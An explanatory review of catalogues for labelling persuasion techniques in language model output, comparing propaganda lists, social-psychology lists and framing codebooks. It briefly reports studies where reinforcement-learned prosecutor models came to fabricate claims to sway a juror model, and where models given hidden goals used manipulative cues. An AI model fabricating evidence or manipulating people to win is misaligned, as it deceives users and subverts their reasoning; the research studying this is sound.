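# Catalogues of persuasion techniques for classifying language model output: how they are built, applied and compared

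## What it means to label persuasion techniques in model output

Labelling persuasion techniques means identifying the methods used in a text to influence readers. An annotator checks the text against a fixed list of named techniques, such as flattery or appeals to fear, and marks which ones occur and where. Much of the computational work began with propaganda in newspaper articles. Researchers now apply the same method to language model output, including ordinary advice from chatbots.

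*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit of everyday chatbot conversations, opens with a student who tells a chatbot that depression is making it hard to complete assignments. The chatbot sympathises and says the student is not alone, since more than 20 million adults in the United States have had a major depressive episode. It adds that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40 per cent, according to a recent survey, and recommends finding out what mental health accommodations the school has. Nobody asked the chatbot to argue for anything, but Poungpeth and colleagues classify the mention of 20 million sufferers as social proof and the 40 per cent rise as evidence-based persuasion.

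A technique here is a named way of trying to influence a reader that someone can point to in the text. The names come from a catalogue (also called a taxonomy, typology or schema), which defines each technique and gives rules for applying the label. The audit relied on a catalogue of 40 techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prints the definitions in a slightly extended version. It defines social proof as highlighting what the majority does or believes, and evidence-based persuasion as using data, statistics and facts to support a claim or decision.

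The two labels are less obvious when compared with those definitions, and choosing them takes some judgement. Twenty million adults are far short of a majority of the country, and the figure is a statistic, so an annotator (a person who applies the catalogue) could reasonably label it evidence-based persuasion too. The rise in demand for counselling also means that other students are seeking help, which is close to social proof.

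A technique's span is the text that carries it, which here is the clause about the 20 million adults. The unit is the piece of text that receives the labels, and it may be a span, a sentence, a paragraph, a conversational turn or a whole document. Poungpeth and colleagues used one chatbot turn as their unit and had a language model name up to three techniques in it, each with an example span. This kind of labelling is called multi-label, because one unit may carry several techniques. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, labelled smaller units. They encouraged their annotators to mark the smallest amount of text in which a technique appears. The average span was 47 characters long, while the average sentence in the articles was 112.5.

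### Telling a technique from its neighbours

The topic of the chatbot's reply is depression at university, and it would stay the same if both statistics were removed. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026), which compares two collections of news articles, therefore measures genre, topic and persuasion techniques separately. The separation matters because the same techniques are used on different topics. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, labelled 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, covering subjects from vaccines to elections, on the premise that the same persuasion techniques recur even though the facts change from claim to claim.

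Tone is harder to separate from persuasion technique. *ExTax* (2026), a system for detecting disinformation, has separate catalogues for persuasion and emotion, but many persuasion techniques work through emotion. Da San Martino and colleagues define loaded language as using words with strong emotional implications to influence an audience. That purpose distinguishes the technique from a sentence that is merely sad or angry. In the depression reply, the opening sympathy is tone. It might also be alliance building, which Wei and colleagues define partly as creating rapport to amplify influence, and an annotator would have to decide that from a few words.

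Only some persuasion techniques are logical fallacies, which are defects in an argument. One is the straw man, in which a writer replaces an opponent's position with a similar one and refutes that instead. Other techniques, such as slogans and flag-waving, may contain no argument. The flowchart that Da San Martino and colleagues gave their annotators first separates fallacies from appeals to emotion. A technique can also be sound. For example, a doctor who explains the trial results for a drug is using evidence-based persuasion.

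A statement that uses a persuasion technique can be true or false. If the chatbot had invented the 40 per cent figure, an annotator who had only the sentence would still label it evidence-based persuasion. Da San Martino and colleagues limited their list to techniques that an annotator can judge from the text alone, and left out card stacking (presenting only the facts that suit one side) because spotting it requires outside sources. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a later competition in detecting propaganda techniques, had the same rule. Wei and colleagues were able to include false information as a technique because each of their test cases came with a fixed set of evidence, against which a labeller could check every claim.

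Guo and colleagues measured what can happen when a reader runs the two ideas together. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rate how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7, and looked at claims about which the model reported no factual basis. After a briefing on the techniques of misinformation, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. The gap between true and false shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44. With one added reminder, that the presence of a persuasion technique does not make a claim false, the gap widened to 1.96. (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini benefited from the briefing even without the reminder, so not every model makes the mistake.)

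A persuasion technique is distinct from its effect. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) treats persuasion as an attempt at influence, which can be present even if it fails. The message to the student still uses social proof even if the 20 million figure doesn't sway the student. Poungpeth and colleagues likewise caution that finding a technique in a message with their labels does not show that the message persuades.

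### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. In its scheme, rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The paper excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion uses threats and other incentives that nobody could resist.

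The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors reserve "persuasion" for rational persuasion. It also notes that many definitions in this area rest on belief and intent, which are awkward to apply to an AI system. El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining manipulative *outputs* by their likely effect on the reader.

They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence. Anyone building a catalogue that marks some techniques as bad has to take a side in this dispute, which no catalogue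 settles.

Propaganda implies a purpose and usually a large audience. Da San Martino and colleagues describe it as influencing people's mindset to advance a specific agenda. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) separates it from disinformation, which is false and intended to harm, whereas propaganda can be true. The vocabulary has since loosened, and *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) uses "persuasion techniques" and "propaganda techniques" as alternative names for the same 23 categories. A propaganda label on a chatbot's reply therefore identifies a pattern in the wording and doesn't show that anyone is running a campaign.

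Catalogues differ in the range of techniques they cover and in how they judge the same technique. Da San Martino and colleagues list 18 propaganda techniques that occur in journalism. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, list eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and appeals to guilt. Wei and colleagues class 31 techniques as "aligned", meaning acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. Their aligned list includes negative emotion appeal, whose definition mentions guilt and fear. A chatbot that frightened a patient into taking prescribed medicine would therefore be classed as manipulative under Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues' catalogue but acceptable under Wei and colleagues'.

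The depression reply is a milder case. It contains at least two techniques from the catalogue that Poungpeth and colleagues used. It would probably contain none of the eight manipulative cues, unless an annotator interpreted the mention of 20 million as social pressure to conform.

### What researchers use the labels for

The simplest use of labels is to describe which techniques a model uses and how often. The rates for all the techniques in a catalogue make up a technique profile. Researchers can compare the profiles of different models, of successive versions of one model, or of models and people, as Poungpeth and colleagues did with five models and replies from Reddit. Chat interfaces can also show labels to users. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built one that tags replies containing any of 17 manipulative tactics and highlights the relevant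 wording.

Labels can also show whether training has changed a model's behaviour in ways that its score does not reflect. Wei and colleagues trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey, using reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good results. The reward depended almost entirely on how far a second model, acting as juror, moved towards conviction. Against a juror model that began with a 10 per cent belief in guilt, the average shift achieved by the smallest model rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over training. An automatic labeller (a trained classifier or, as in this case, a prompted language model that applies the catalogue in place of a person) showed how. By the end of training, nearly every game against the sceptical juror contained false information, and the average number of fabricated claims had risen from about one per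 game to more than six.

Because the juror in those games was a machine, they don't show whether people change their minds. That requires experiments on people, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveys many of them. Participants typically state an opinion, read a message or talk with a model, and state their opinion again. Some studies also record intentions or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, either talked with a model for at least five turns or read a set of cards with no AI involved, and then rated it again. Afterwards they could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers counted manipulative cues separately, and the frequency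 of cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds.

Labelling is still useful because it needs only the text, so a developer can label thousands of replies before releasing a model, without exposing anyone to them. There is also an ethical reason to label, since Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person by subverting their reasoning, whatever the outcome. On that view, attempts are worth counting even when they fail.

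### Four questions to ask of any result

Akbulut and colleagues found a manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when they instructed it to use such cues, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal. The meaning of those percentages depends on which catalogue the researchers applied, which unit they counted, who or what did the labelling, and what they compared the result with.

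The catalogue here is the list of eight cues, which the researchers chose after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Flattery is not among them, so a reply that used only flattery would count as free of manipulation.

The unit is a single reply. Had the researchers counted whole conversations, both percentages would have been higher with no change in the model's behaviour. Suppose that each reply had an independent 30.3 per cent chance of containing a cue. A conversation with five replies would then contain at least one cue with probability 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵, or about 84 per cent. The same sum turns 8.8 per cent into 37. The ratio between the two conditions drops from 3.4 to 2.3. (Replies within one conversation are not really independent, so the true figures would differ, but they would move in the same direction.)

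The labeller was a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Akbulut and colleagues checked it against 5,401 annotations by crowd-workers, experts and members of their own team. The check covered conversations about public policy, the only subject for which they report cue rates, although their experiments also included finance and health.

The two percentages come from one model under two sets of instructions, so the difference between them shows the effect of the instructions. No human wrote replies for the study, so we can't tell whether 8.8 per cent is high compared with a human campaigner arguing for the same policy. The cue rates also depended on who the model was talking to, and rose under both sets of instructions when Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones.

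## The main catalogues and where their categories come from

Most of the catalogues that researchers apply to language model output come from one of two traditions. One began with American propaganda analysts of the 1930s, who wanted to teach the public to recognise the methods of demagogues, and the other with social psychologists' studies of why people agree to requests. A catalogue's origin matters because the same chatbot reply can contain many techniques according to a list from one tradition and none according to a list from the other.

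### Seven devices become eighteen techniques

In *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee analysed the speeches of Father Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large American radio audience. They wrote it for the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which social scientists, journalists and educators ran from 1937 to 1942, and used the Institute's list of seven devices. Name calling gives a person or idea a bad label, and a glittering generality gives it a vaguely admirable one, such as "freedom". Transfer borrows the prestige of something respected, such as a flag or a church. Testimonial uses a recommendation from a well-known person. Plain folks is the speaker's claim to be just like the audience, and band wagon is the claim that everyone else has already joined. Card stacking is the one-sided selection of facts.

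The number of techniques varies by author. In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues found seven in a 1939 work by Clyde Miller, a founder of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, at least 24 in a book on argument by Anthony Weston, and 69 on Wikipedia. They attributed the differences mainly to authors ignoring some techniques or defining one broadly enough to cover several on another list.

Their own 18 techniques for news articles draw on all of these lists and on other works. They credit name calling to Miller, loaded language and red herring (bringing in irrelevant material to divert attention) to Weston, and the straw man to the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. The list therefore includes both emotive wording and faults of reasoning, which take up longer passages. In their corpus, spans of loaded language average 24 characters, while spans of causal oversimplification (assuming one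 cause where there are several) average 121.

The catalogue for news keeps two of the seven devices, name calling and bandwagon. It makes testimonial part of appeal to authority, which covers both real experts and people the writer merely presents as experts. It drops card stacking, glittering generalities, transfer and plain folks.

The 18 techniques also differ widely in frequency. Loaded language and name calling account for 3,841 of the 7,485 labels in the corpus, just over half, while bandwagon has 17 and straw man 15. A high count of "propaganda techniques" on a news site, measured by this list, therefore mostly reflects the site's choice of adjectives and nouns.

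### Memes, six families and parliamentary debates

The list then changed with each new kind of text. SemEval-2020 Task 11 used a version with 14 techniques. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) went back to the full 18 and added four for memes, meaning photographs with a short text on top. Two of the four, glittering generalities and transfer, were old devices. The others were smears, which are efforts to damage someone's reputation, and appeal to strong emotions. Transfer and appeal to strong emotions were reserved for images, so only 20 of the 22 can occur in text.

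Dimitrov and colleagues had annotators label the text of 950 memes first and then the complete memes. The annotators found smears, a category the news list did not include, in 263 memes from the text alone and in 602 once they could see the picture, which made smears the most common technique.

A larger revision followed in 2023, when Jakub Piskorski and others extended the list for news articles in six languages. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, print its 23 techniques with short definitions. They name five additions to the 2019 list, all of them techniques that the team had often come across in the news:

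- Appeal to hypocrisy: charging the target with inconsistency.
- Questioning the reputation: making strong negative claims about the target's character instead of arguing about the topic.
- Appeal to values: linking an idea to values that the audience holds.
- Consequential oversimplification: asserting that one step will set off a chain of increasingly improbable consequences.
- Appeal to time: arguing that the moment for an action has come.

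Two of the five new techniques resemble earlier ones. Questioning the reputation largely overlaps with smears in the meme list, and appeal to values is close to a glittering generality. All 18 older techniques remained, some under new names. For example, bandwagon became appeal to popularity, and the thought-terminating cliché ("it is what it is") became conversation killer.

The 2023 version also grouped the techniques into six broad families, which later versions have kept. The SlavicNLP 2025 shared task, a competition on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages, added two techniques, bringing the total to 25. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 25 and defines each with examples. The table shows which family each technique belongs to and gives the year beside each one added since 2019.

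| Family | What the techniques have in common | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | They target a person, group or activity instead of the topic | Name calling or labelling; guilt by association; casting doubt; appeal to hypocrisy (2023); questioning the reputation (2023) |
| Justification | They support a statement with an explanation or appeal | Flag waving; appeal to authority; appeal to popularity; appeal to fear or prejudice; appeal to values (2023) |
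| Distraction | They draw attention away from the main topic | Straw man; red herring; whataboutism; appeal to pity (2025) |
| Simplification | They oversimplify causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification; false dilemma or no choice; consequential oversimplification (2023); false equivalence (2025) |
| Call | They urge the reader to act or think in some way, without an argument | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time (2023) |
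| Manipulative wording | They use loaded, confusing or exaggerated language to affect the reader emotionally | Loaded language; obfuscation, vagueness or confusion; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

The example for appeal to pity is a plea to acquit a defendant because a conviction would leave ten children without a parent at home. False equivalence means treating two very different things as equal because they share one characteristic. Piskorski and colleagues found only 74 cases of false equivalence among 7,412 labelled spans, the fewest of any technique. They say that an annotator needs a deep understanding of the issues to see that such a comparison is flawed. This requirement fits poorly with the principle behind the 2019 list, which included only techniques that an annotator can judge from the text.

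The family names sound like accusations, but the definitions often apply regardless of the cause a technique serves. Piskorski and colleagues illustrate appeal to time with Martin Luther King's "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy." An annotator who follows the rules has to label that line with a technique from the same catalogue that includes name calling and guilt by association.

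### From principles of influence to forty techniques

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, wrote *Influence* (1984) about what he called compliance professionals, people whose work is to get others to say yes. He argued that people with too much information to weigh fall back on rules of thumb. These rules usually serve them well, but anyone who knows the rules can exploit them. Cialdini named six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added unity, the influence of a shared identity.

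Principles such as Cialdini's describe tendencies in the audience, so a researcher who wants to label text must first work out what a writer does to trigger them. The resulting techniques can differ greatly from Cialdini's own examples. Guo and colleagues derived 48 misinformation strategies from fact-checked claims, then arranged 37 of them in 13 theoretical groups, 21 of them under Cialdini's principles. They placed urgency under scarcity, which is easy to follow, but they placed cherry-picking and false dichotomy under commitment and consistency. They connect that principle with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, whereas Cialdini's typical case was closer to a salesperson who first gets a customer to make a small promise.

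Guo and colleagues found no strategy that belonged under reciprocity. They suggest that reciprocity needs an exchange between people, whereas their corpus consisted of single claims. A chatbot conversation allows an exchange, which is one reason researchers who study chatbots often prefer catalogues made for dialogue.

An early one came from a charity experiment. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired up online workers for 1,017 typed conversations in which one partner tried to persuade the other to donate part of the payment for the task to Save the Children. They then labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten strategies. Seven are appeals:

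- Logical appeal: using reasoning and evidence.
- Emotion appeal: telling stories, or eliciting empathy, anger or guilt.
- Credibility appeal: citing credentials and the organisation's impact to earn trust.
- Foot-in-the-door: asking for a small donation first and a larger one later.
- Self-modeling: announcing one's own intention to donate, as an example to follow.
- Personal story: describing someone's experience of donating, or a good outcome for a beneficiary.
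- Donation information: explaining how the donation works.

The other three are inquiries, which are questions that prepare for persuasion. They concern the charity, the partner's views of the task, and the partner's life. "Do you have kids?" therefore counts as persuasion, even though it makes no claim.

Some of the list's categories reflect Cialdini's influence, such as foot-in-the-door, which works through the wish to be consistent, one of his principles. But the list fits its task very closely, and some of its categories have no obvious meaning elsewhere. For example, explaining the donation procedure doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps someone choose a laptop.

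*Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (2021) lists eight more general strategies. Five of them (commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity) let readers decide by simple rules, while the other three (credibility, evidence and impact) require readers to evaluate the information on its merits. The list therefore counts sound evidence as a form of persuasion.

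The catalogue of Zeng and colleagues (2024), compiled in research on model safeguards, is much larger, with 40 techniques in 15 families. Poungpeth and colleagues refer to several of the families by name, among them information-based, emotion-based, appraisal-based and reflection-based techniques. The following definitions come from the reprint by Wei and colleagues:

- Logical appeal: using logic and reasoning to influence people, not necessarily with much information.
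- Expert endorsement: citing domain experts in support of a claim.
- Public commitment: getting someone to state or write down a commitment in public.
- Complimenting: saying positive things about others to increase liking and influence.
- Time pressure: allowing only a limited time for a decision.
- Reflective thinking: helping others reflect on their own reasons, for example by asking questions.

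The list includes most of Cialdini's principles, often divided into several techniques. Scarcity covers time pressure and supply scarcity, and commitment includes foot-in-the-door and public commitment. Authority has separate entries for domain experts and for other trusted sources, such as major media outlets. The list also goes well beyond Cialdini's principles, with data and logic near the top and threats, rumours and false information towards the end.

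Some of these distinctions go unused. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) describes a comparable list of 41 strategies in 11 categories, which a language model applied to the turns of charity-donation dialogues. The model never used five of the 41 and found scarcity in only two turns. A label may be rare because persuaders avoid the technique, or because a conversation about a small donation gives them little chance to use it.

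### One word for different things

The catalogues share much of their vocabulary, but the meanings vary. Cialdini uses "reciprocity" for the obligation people feel to return a favour. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework organised around classical appeals such as pathos, similarly defines it as a concession or debt that creates an obligation to comply. Zeng and colleagues call that technique "favor" and use "reciprocity" for adapting to the other person's arguments or style, sometimes by restating what that person has said. Poungpeth and colleagues, who used Zeng and colleagues' list, found more reciprocity in the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash than in those of the five models overall. Readers who know Cialdini's sense could misread this result, because the label could refer to a reply as ordinary as "It sounds like you're exhausted."

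The word "framing" causes more trouble, because it names both a single technique and an entire system of categories.

In communication research, the standard definition of framing comes from the media scholar Robert Entman, who says that a writer frames a subject by selecting certain aspects of it and making them more prominent. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) includes this definition in a prompt for a language model to find the frames in news coverage of mpox.

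Frames for one story, such as the mpox outbreak, cannot be compared with frames for another. Amber Boydstun and colleagues therefore published the Policy Frames Codebook in 2014, with generic frames meant for any policy issue. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) traces its use from immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage to gun control, the death penalty and climate, the six issues of a collection of articles called the Media Frames Corpus. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) lists all 14 frames, plus a category for anything else:

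- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence
- policy prescription and evaluation
- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public sentiment
- political
- external regulation and reputation

The definitions are broad. *A Study on Scaling Up Multilingual News Framing Analysis* (2024) defines cultural identity as the traditions, customs or values of a social group in relation to a policy issue, and morality as views or actions that stem from religious principles, duties, ethics or social responsibilities.

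Researchers commonly report these frames for whole articles, and one article can have several. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini assigned an average of 3.72 frames per article across 1,000 articles. Frames can also be assigned to shorter passages. *Semantic Matching Against a Corpus* (2018) points out that annotators of the Media Frames Corpus could mark any span with any frame. For the multilingual study, students labelled single sentences.

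*Decoding News Narratives* (2024) reports an objection by Ali and Hassan (2022) that the codebook's broad dimensions conflate frames with topics. The objection has some force. A report on a murder trial is likely to be labelled "crime and punishment" whether the reporter argues for mercy or a longer sentence, so the label gives little information about how the text tries to influence readers.

In Zeng and colleagues' list, by contrast, framing is one of 40 techniques. It means emphasising the positive or negative side of information, or what the reader might lose rather than gain. A surgeon uses it by telling a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation rather than that 10 per cent die. Both versions are about health and safety, so they would fall into the same category in the codebook.

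One example that Poungpeth and colleagues gave their automatic labeller fits both senses of framing. A chatbot acknowledges that news about deaths from smoking has affected the user, then adds the "good news" that quitting can greatly reduce the risk. The passage counts as framing because it presents the facts in a hopeful way. Under the codebook, its frame would again be health and safety, and so would the frame of a bare table of death rates, which presents nothing hopefully.

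A rate of "framing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which catalogue was used. Poungpeth and colleagues found the technique in 34.3 per cent of chatbot turns, second only to logical appeal. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* found it in 7.1 per cent of donation turns. The two studies used different texts and labelling models, but their categories also differ, since the donation study labels loss aversion separately from framing. The generic frames average 3.72 per article, which implies that nearly every article is framed in some way. *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) describes frame detection and persuasion technique detection as separate tasks in the 2023 competition that used the 23-technique list. Systems had to find the techniques in each paragraph.

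Rhetorical devices have a less settled place in the catalogues, and repetition is the clearest example. Da San Martino and colleagues defined it as repeating a message until the audience accepts it, which is a campaigning tactic. The definition in the Slavic corpus also covers repeated words, phrases, stories and imagery. One of its examples is a Bulgarian speaker who says that a country will not be ready in six months, in a year or in two years, beginning each time with the same words. This is anaphora, a figure from classical rhetoric that a speaker can use within a single sentence. Stefanovitch and Piskorski acknowledge that their repetition label is inconsistent and combines two very different definitions.

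Other rhetorical figures fall under wider categories. Exaggeration corresponds roughly to hyperbole. No version of the propaganda list has a label for metaphor, but metaphors can appear under other labels. For example, the Slavic corpus illustrates obfuscation with an expensive dollar that becomes a "vacuum cleaner" for the world's capital. The 40-technique list has no entry for repeating one's own message. Its closest entry is reciprocity, in which a speaker repeats the other person's message.

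### What each line can register

The next table compares the catalogues. "Leaves out" means that a catalogue has no category for something, even if an annotator could force it under another label.

| Catalogue | Categories | Levels | Intended text | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee (1939) | 7 | One | Speeches and other propaganda | Faults of reasoning such as the straw man |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | 18 | One | News articles | Sound evidence; card stacking |
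| Dimitrov and colleagues | 22, two for images only | One | Memes | Sound evidence; plain folks |
| 2023 list, in Stefanovitch and Piskorski | 23 | Two, with 6 families | News articles in six languages | Sound evidence; techniques found only in images |
| Piskorski and colleagues | 25 | Two, with 6 families | Parliamentary debates and social media | Sound evidence; flattery and encouragement |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Two, appeals and inquiries | Charity-donation dialogues | Threats; false information; attacks on opponents |
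| Zeng and colleagues (2024) | 40 | Two, with 15 families | Messages from one party to another | Whataboutism and the straw man; name calling; repetition |
| Guo and colleagues | 48 | Two, with 13 groups and a remainder | Single fact-checked claims | Reciprocity |
| Policy Frames Codebook (2014) | 14 frames and "other" | One | News about policy issues | Persuasion techniques as such |

The lists differ mainly in how they treat good arguments. In the propaganda catalogues, the closest match seems to be the justification family, which covers statements with a supporting explanation or appeal. Its five techniques are appeals to group pride, authority, popularity, fear and values, so none of them covers trial data or a valid inference.

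In 2019, appeal to authority meant saying that a claim is true simply because an authority supports it, without any other evidence. The definition in the Slavic corpus says that citing an invalid authority is a fallacy and citing a valid one is not, but it puts both under the same label. The technique differs from ordinary sourcing in tone, because the writer uses the authority's name to persuade. The label could therefore apply both to a doctor who invokes the World Health Organization this way and to a blogger who invokes a film star.

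For example, an annotator using the 25-technique list would probably mark neither of the two statistics that Poungpeth and colleagues labelled in the chatbot's reply to the depressed student (see the previous section). The list has no category for statistics in general, and its category "appeal to popularity" requires a claim that everybody, or a large majority, agrees or acts in some way.

This matters particularly for language models because so much of what they write is explanation. Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeal in 68.9 per cent of chatbot turns. One of their examples explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings by supplying a lower, controlled dose. An annotator using a propaganda list would usually leave such passages unlabelled. If a developer trained a model to replace its slogans with trial results, the number of labelled techniques would fall, although the output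 might contain as much persuasion as before.

The social-psychology lists have the opposite weakness. They count reasoning as a technique, which makes it hard to distinguish an attempt to persuade from an answer to a question. The definition of logical appeal requires that the speaker use logic "to influence people", but an explanation of nicotine patches looks the same whether the chatbot is recommending them or describing them. A model may therefore have a high rate of logical appeal mainly because it explains things.

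These lists also cover conflict poorly. Wang and colleagues studied a persuader and a partner, and most of the 40 techniques likewise concern what one party does to move another, such as complimenting them, reminding them of past favours or encouraging them. The propaganda lists were built around a speaker, an audience and an enemy. Every technique in the attack on reputation family needs a target, as do straw man and whataboutism. In the Slavic corpus, for example, a Bulgarian politician concedes that things went well in Croatia and immediately asks about Estonia and Finland, which is labelled whataboutism. The 40-technique list has no equivalent category. Its closest are rumours and misrepresentation, but the politician's question need not involve either.

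A chatbot that comforts a student is therefore easier to describe with the social-psychology lists, and one that writes attack lines for a candidate is easier to describe with the propaganda lists. Even a catalogue that fits its texts will miss some attempts to persuade. Stefanovitch and Piskorski report that just under 3 per cent of the labels annotators assigned were "other", which they used when they saw an attempt that matched none of the 23 techniques.

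Some recent work draws on both lines. *Persuasion Index* treats propaganda as a single label within pathos, next to reciprocity and scarcity, and so combines identity-based appeals and distortions of logic in one category. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) keeps the detail, listing the 23 techniques followed by a shortened version of the 40. Using both lists closes many of the gaps but also causes double counting. Another speaker in the Slavic corpus cites a poll in which 78 per cent of Bulgarians oppose sending weapons to Ukraine. That sentence is an appeal to popularity on the first list, and on the second it could be social proof, evidence-based persuasion or both.

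## Building a catalogue and its labelling rules

Every existing catalogue leaves something out, so language model researchers often build their own or adapt someone else's. They decide what the catalogue is for, gather candidate techniques, merge some and split others, and write definitions with examples. Then they test the rules on a small sample, revise them, and finalise the wording before the main labelling starts.

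A catalogue's purpose comes first because it determines which techniques are worth keeping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how chatbots steer shoppers. Participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, and in some conditions they told the chatbot to push those. To compare how the chatbot treated sponsored books and the rest, they needed techniques that could apply to either. Their catalogue has six ways of promoting a book and five of disparaging one, and annotators check every book against all eleven.

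In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) wanted to explain why some models change people's political views more than others. They dropped confident and assertive language from their candidate techniques because its ratings did not vary between models or prompts. That uniformity would have been a finding in a study of how chatbots sound.

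### Gathering candidate techniques

Candidate techniques can come from the research literature. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) set out to build a list that would suit any one-to-one conversation. They searched three databases covering psychology, linguistics and computing, screened 2,129 records, and drew techniques from 34 articles. The articles covered settings such as business negotiations, family decisions, medical consultations and the online grooming of children. Muir and colleagues kept the 42 techniques that appeared in several settings and grouped them under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure.

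A list made this way is grounded in theory and evidence, but it can include only techniques that somebody has already studied. Muir and colleagues left out research on mass persuasion. They also acknowledge that their list lacks some behaviour that researchers have observed in language models or warned about, such as gaslighting and expressions of trust. Keeping only techniques that appear in several settings also excludes those specific to one setting, and conversation with a chatbot may well have techniques of its own.

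An easier method is to take an existing list and add the techniques that annotators keep finding. The propaganda list for news grew from 18 techniques to 23 this way. Older labels stay usable, but annotators who have learnt a list tend to look for what is on it. If an attempt at persuasion half fits an old category, they will probably put it there instead of suggesting a new one. The extended list also inherits the gaps of the original, and the propaganda list still had no category for sound evidence after its five additions.

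Researchers can also start from the model's output, without an existing list. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, two of the researchers independently wrote open-ended comments on the product descriptions in a small sample of conversations. They met to compare comments, grouped the recurring patterns and drafted definitions, then repeated this on new conversations until both thought the list was stable and complete. One category they found was "understated description", which means flat, minimal wording that gives the reader no reason to want a book. A literature review would probably not have suggested this category, because the text contains no appeal and is noticeable only next to a glowing description of another book.

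A catalogue built from data misses any technique that the sample lacks. Salvi and colleagues included "negative fabrication", a demonstrably false claim that makes a book look worse, although neither people nor models found a case of it in the sample used to check the labels. They kept it because it mattered conceptually, so even this catalogue is partly based on theory.

### How a model proposed ten strategies

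Chen and colleagues gave most of the discovery to a language model. Their material was 4,790 conversations from an experiment in November 2025, in which four models argued against participants' views on a 15-dollar minimum wage or on cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Each model worked under one of two prompts. The plain prompt simply asked it to persuade, and the information prompt told it to rely on facts and evidence. That made eight conditions. The procedure then went as follows:

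1. The researchers chose five pairs of conditions to compare. Two pairs set the plain prompt against the information prompt, once for GPT-5 and once for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two more set GPT-5 against Claude, once under each prompt. The last compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 under the plain prompt.
2. For each pair, they gave GPT-5 mini ten complete conversations from either side. They told it how persuasive each side had been on average and asked for the three likeliest causes of the difference, in order of importance.
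3. They did this for five batches of conversations per pair, then gave the model all five analyses and asked which causes were consistent between them.
4. They merged causes that described much the same thing. Citing named sources and citing numbers, for example, became one strategy.
5. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, rated every conversation on each strategy from 1 to 5.

The ten remaining strategies are asking about the user's situation, replying to the user's specific claims, offering concrete alternatives or compromises, rapport and affirmation, calls to action, collaborative framing, argumentative framing, hedging and trade-offs, explicit sources and numbers, and appeals to morals and values. Several of them, such as replying to the user's specific claims, are possible only in conversation and so can't appear in a news article.

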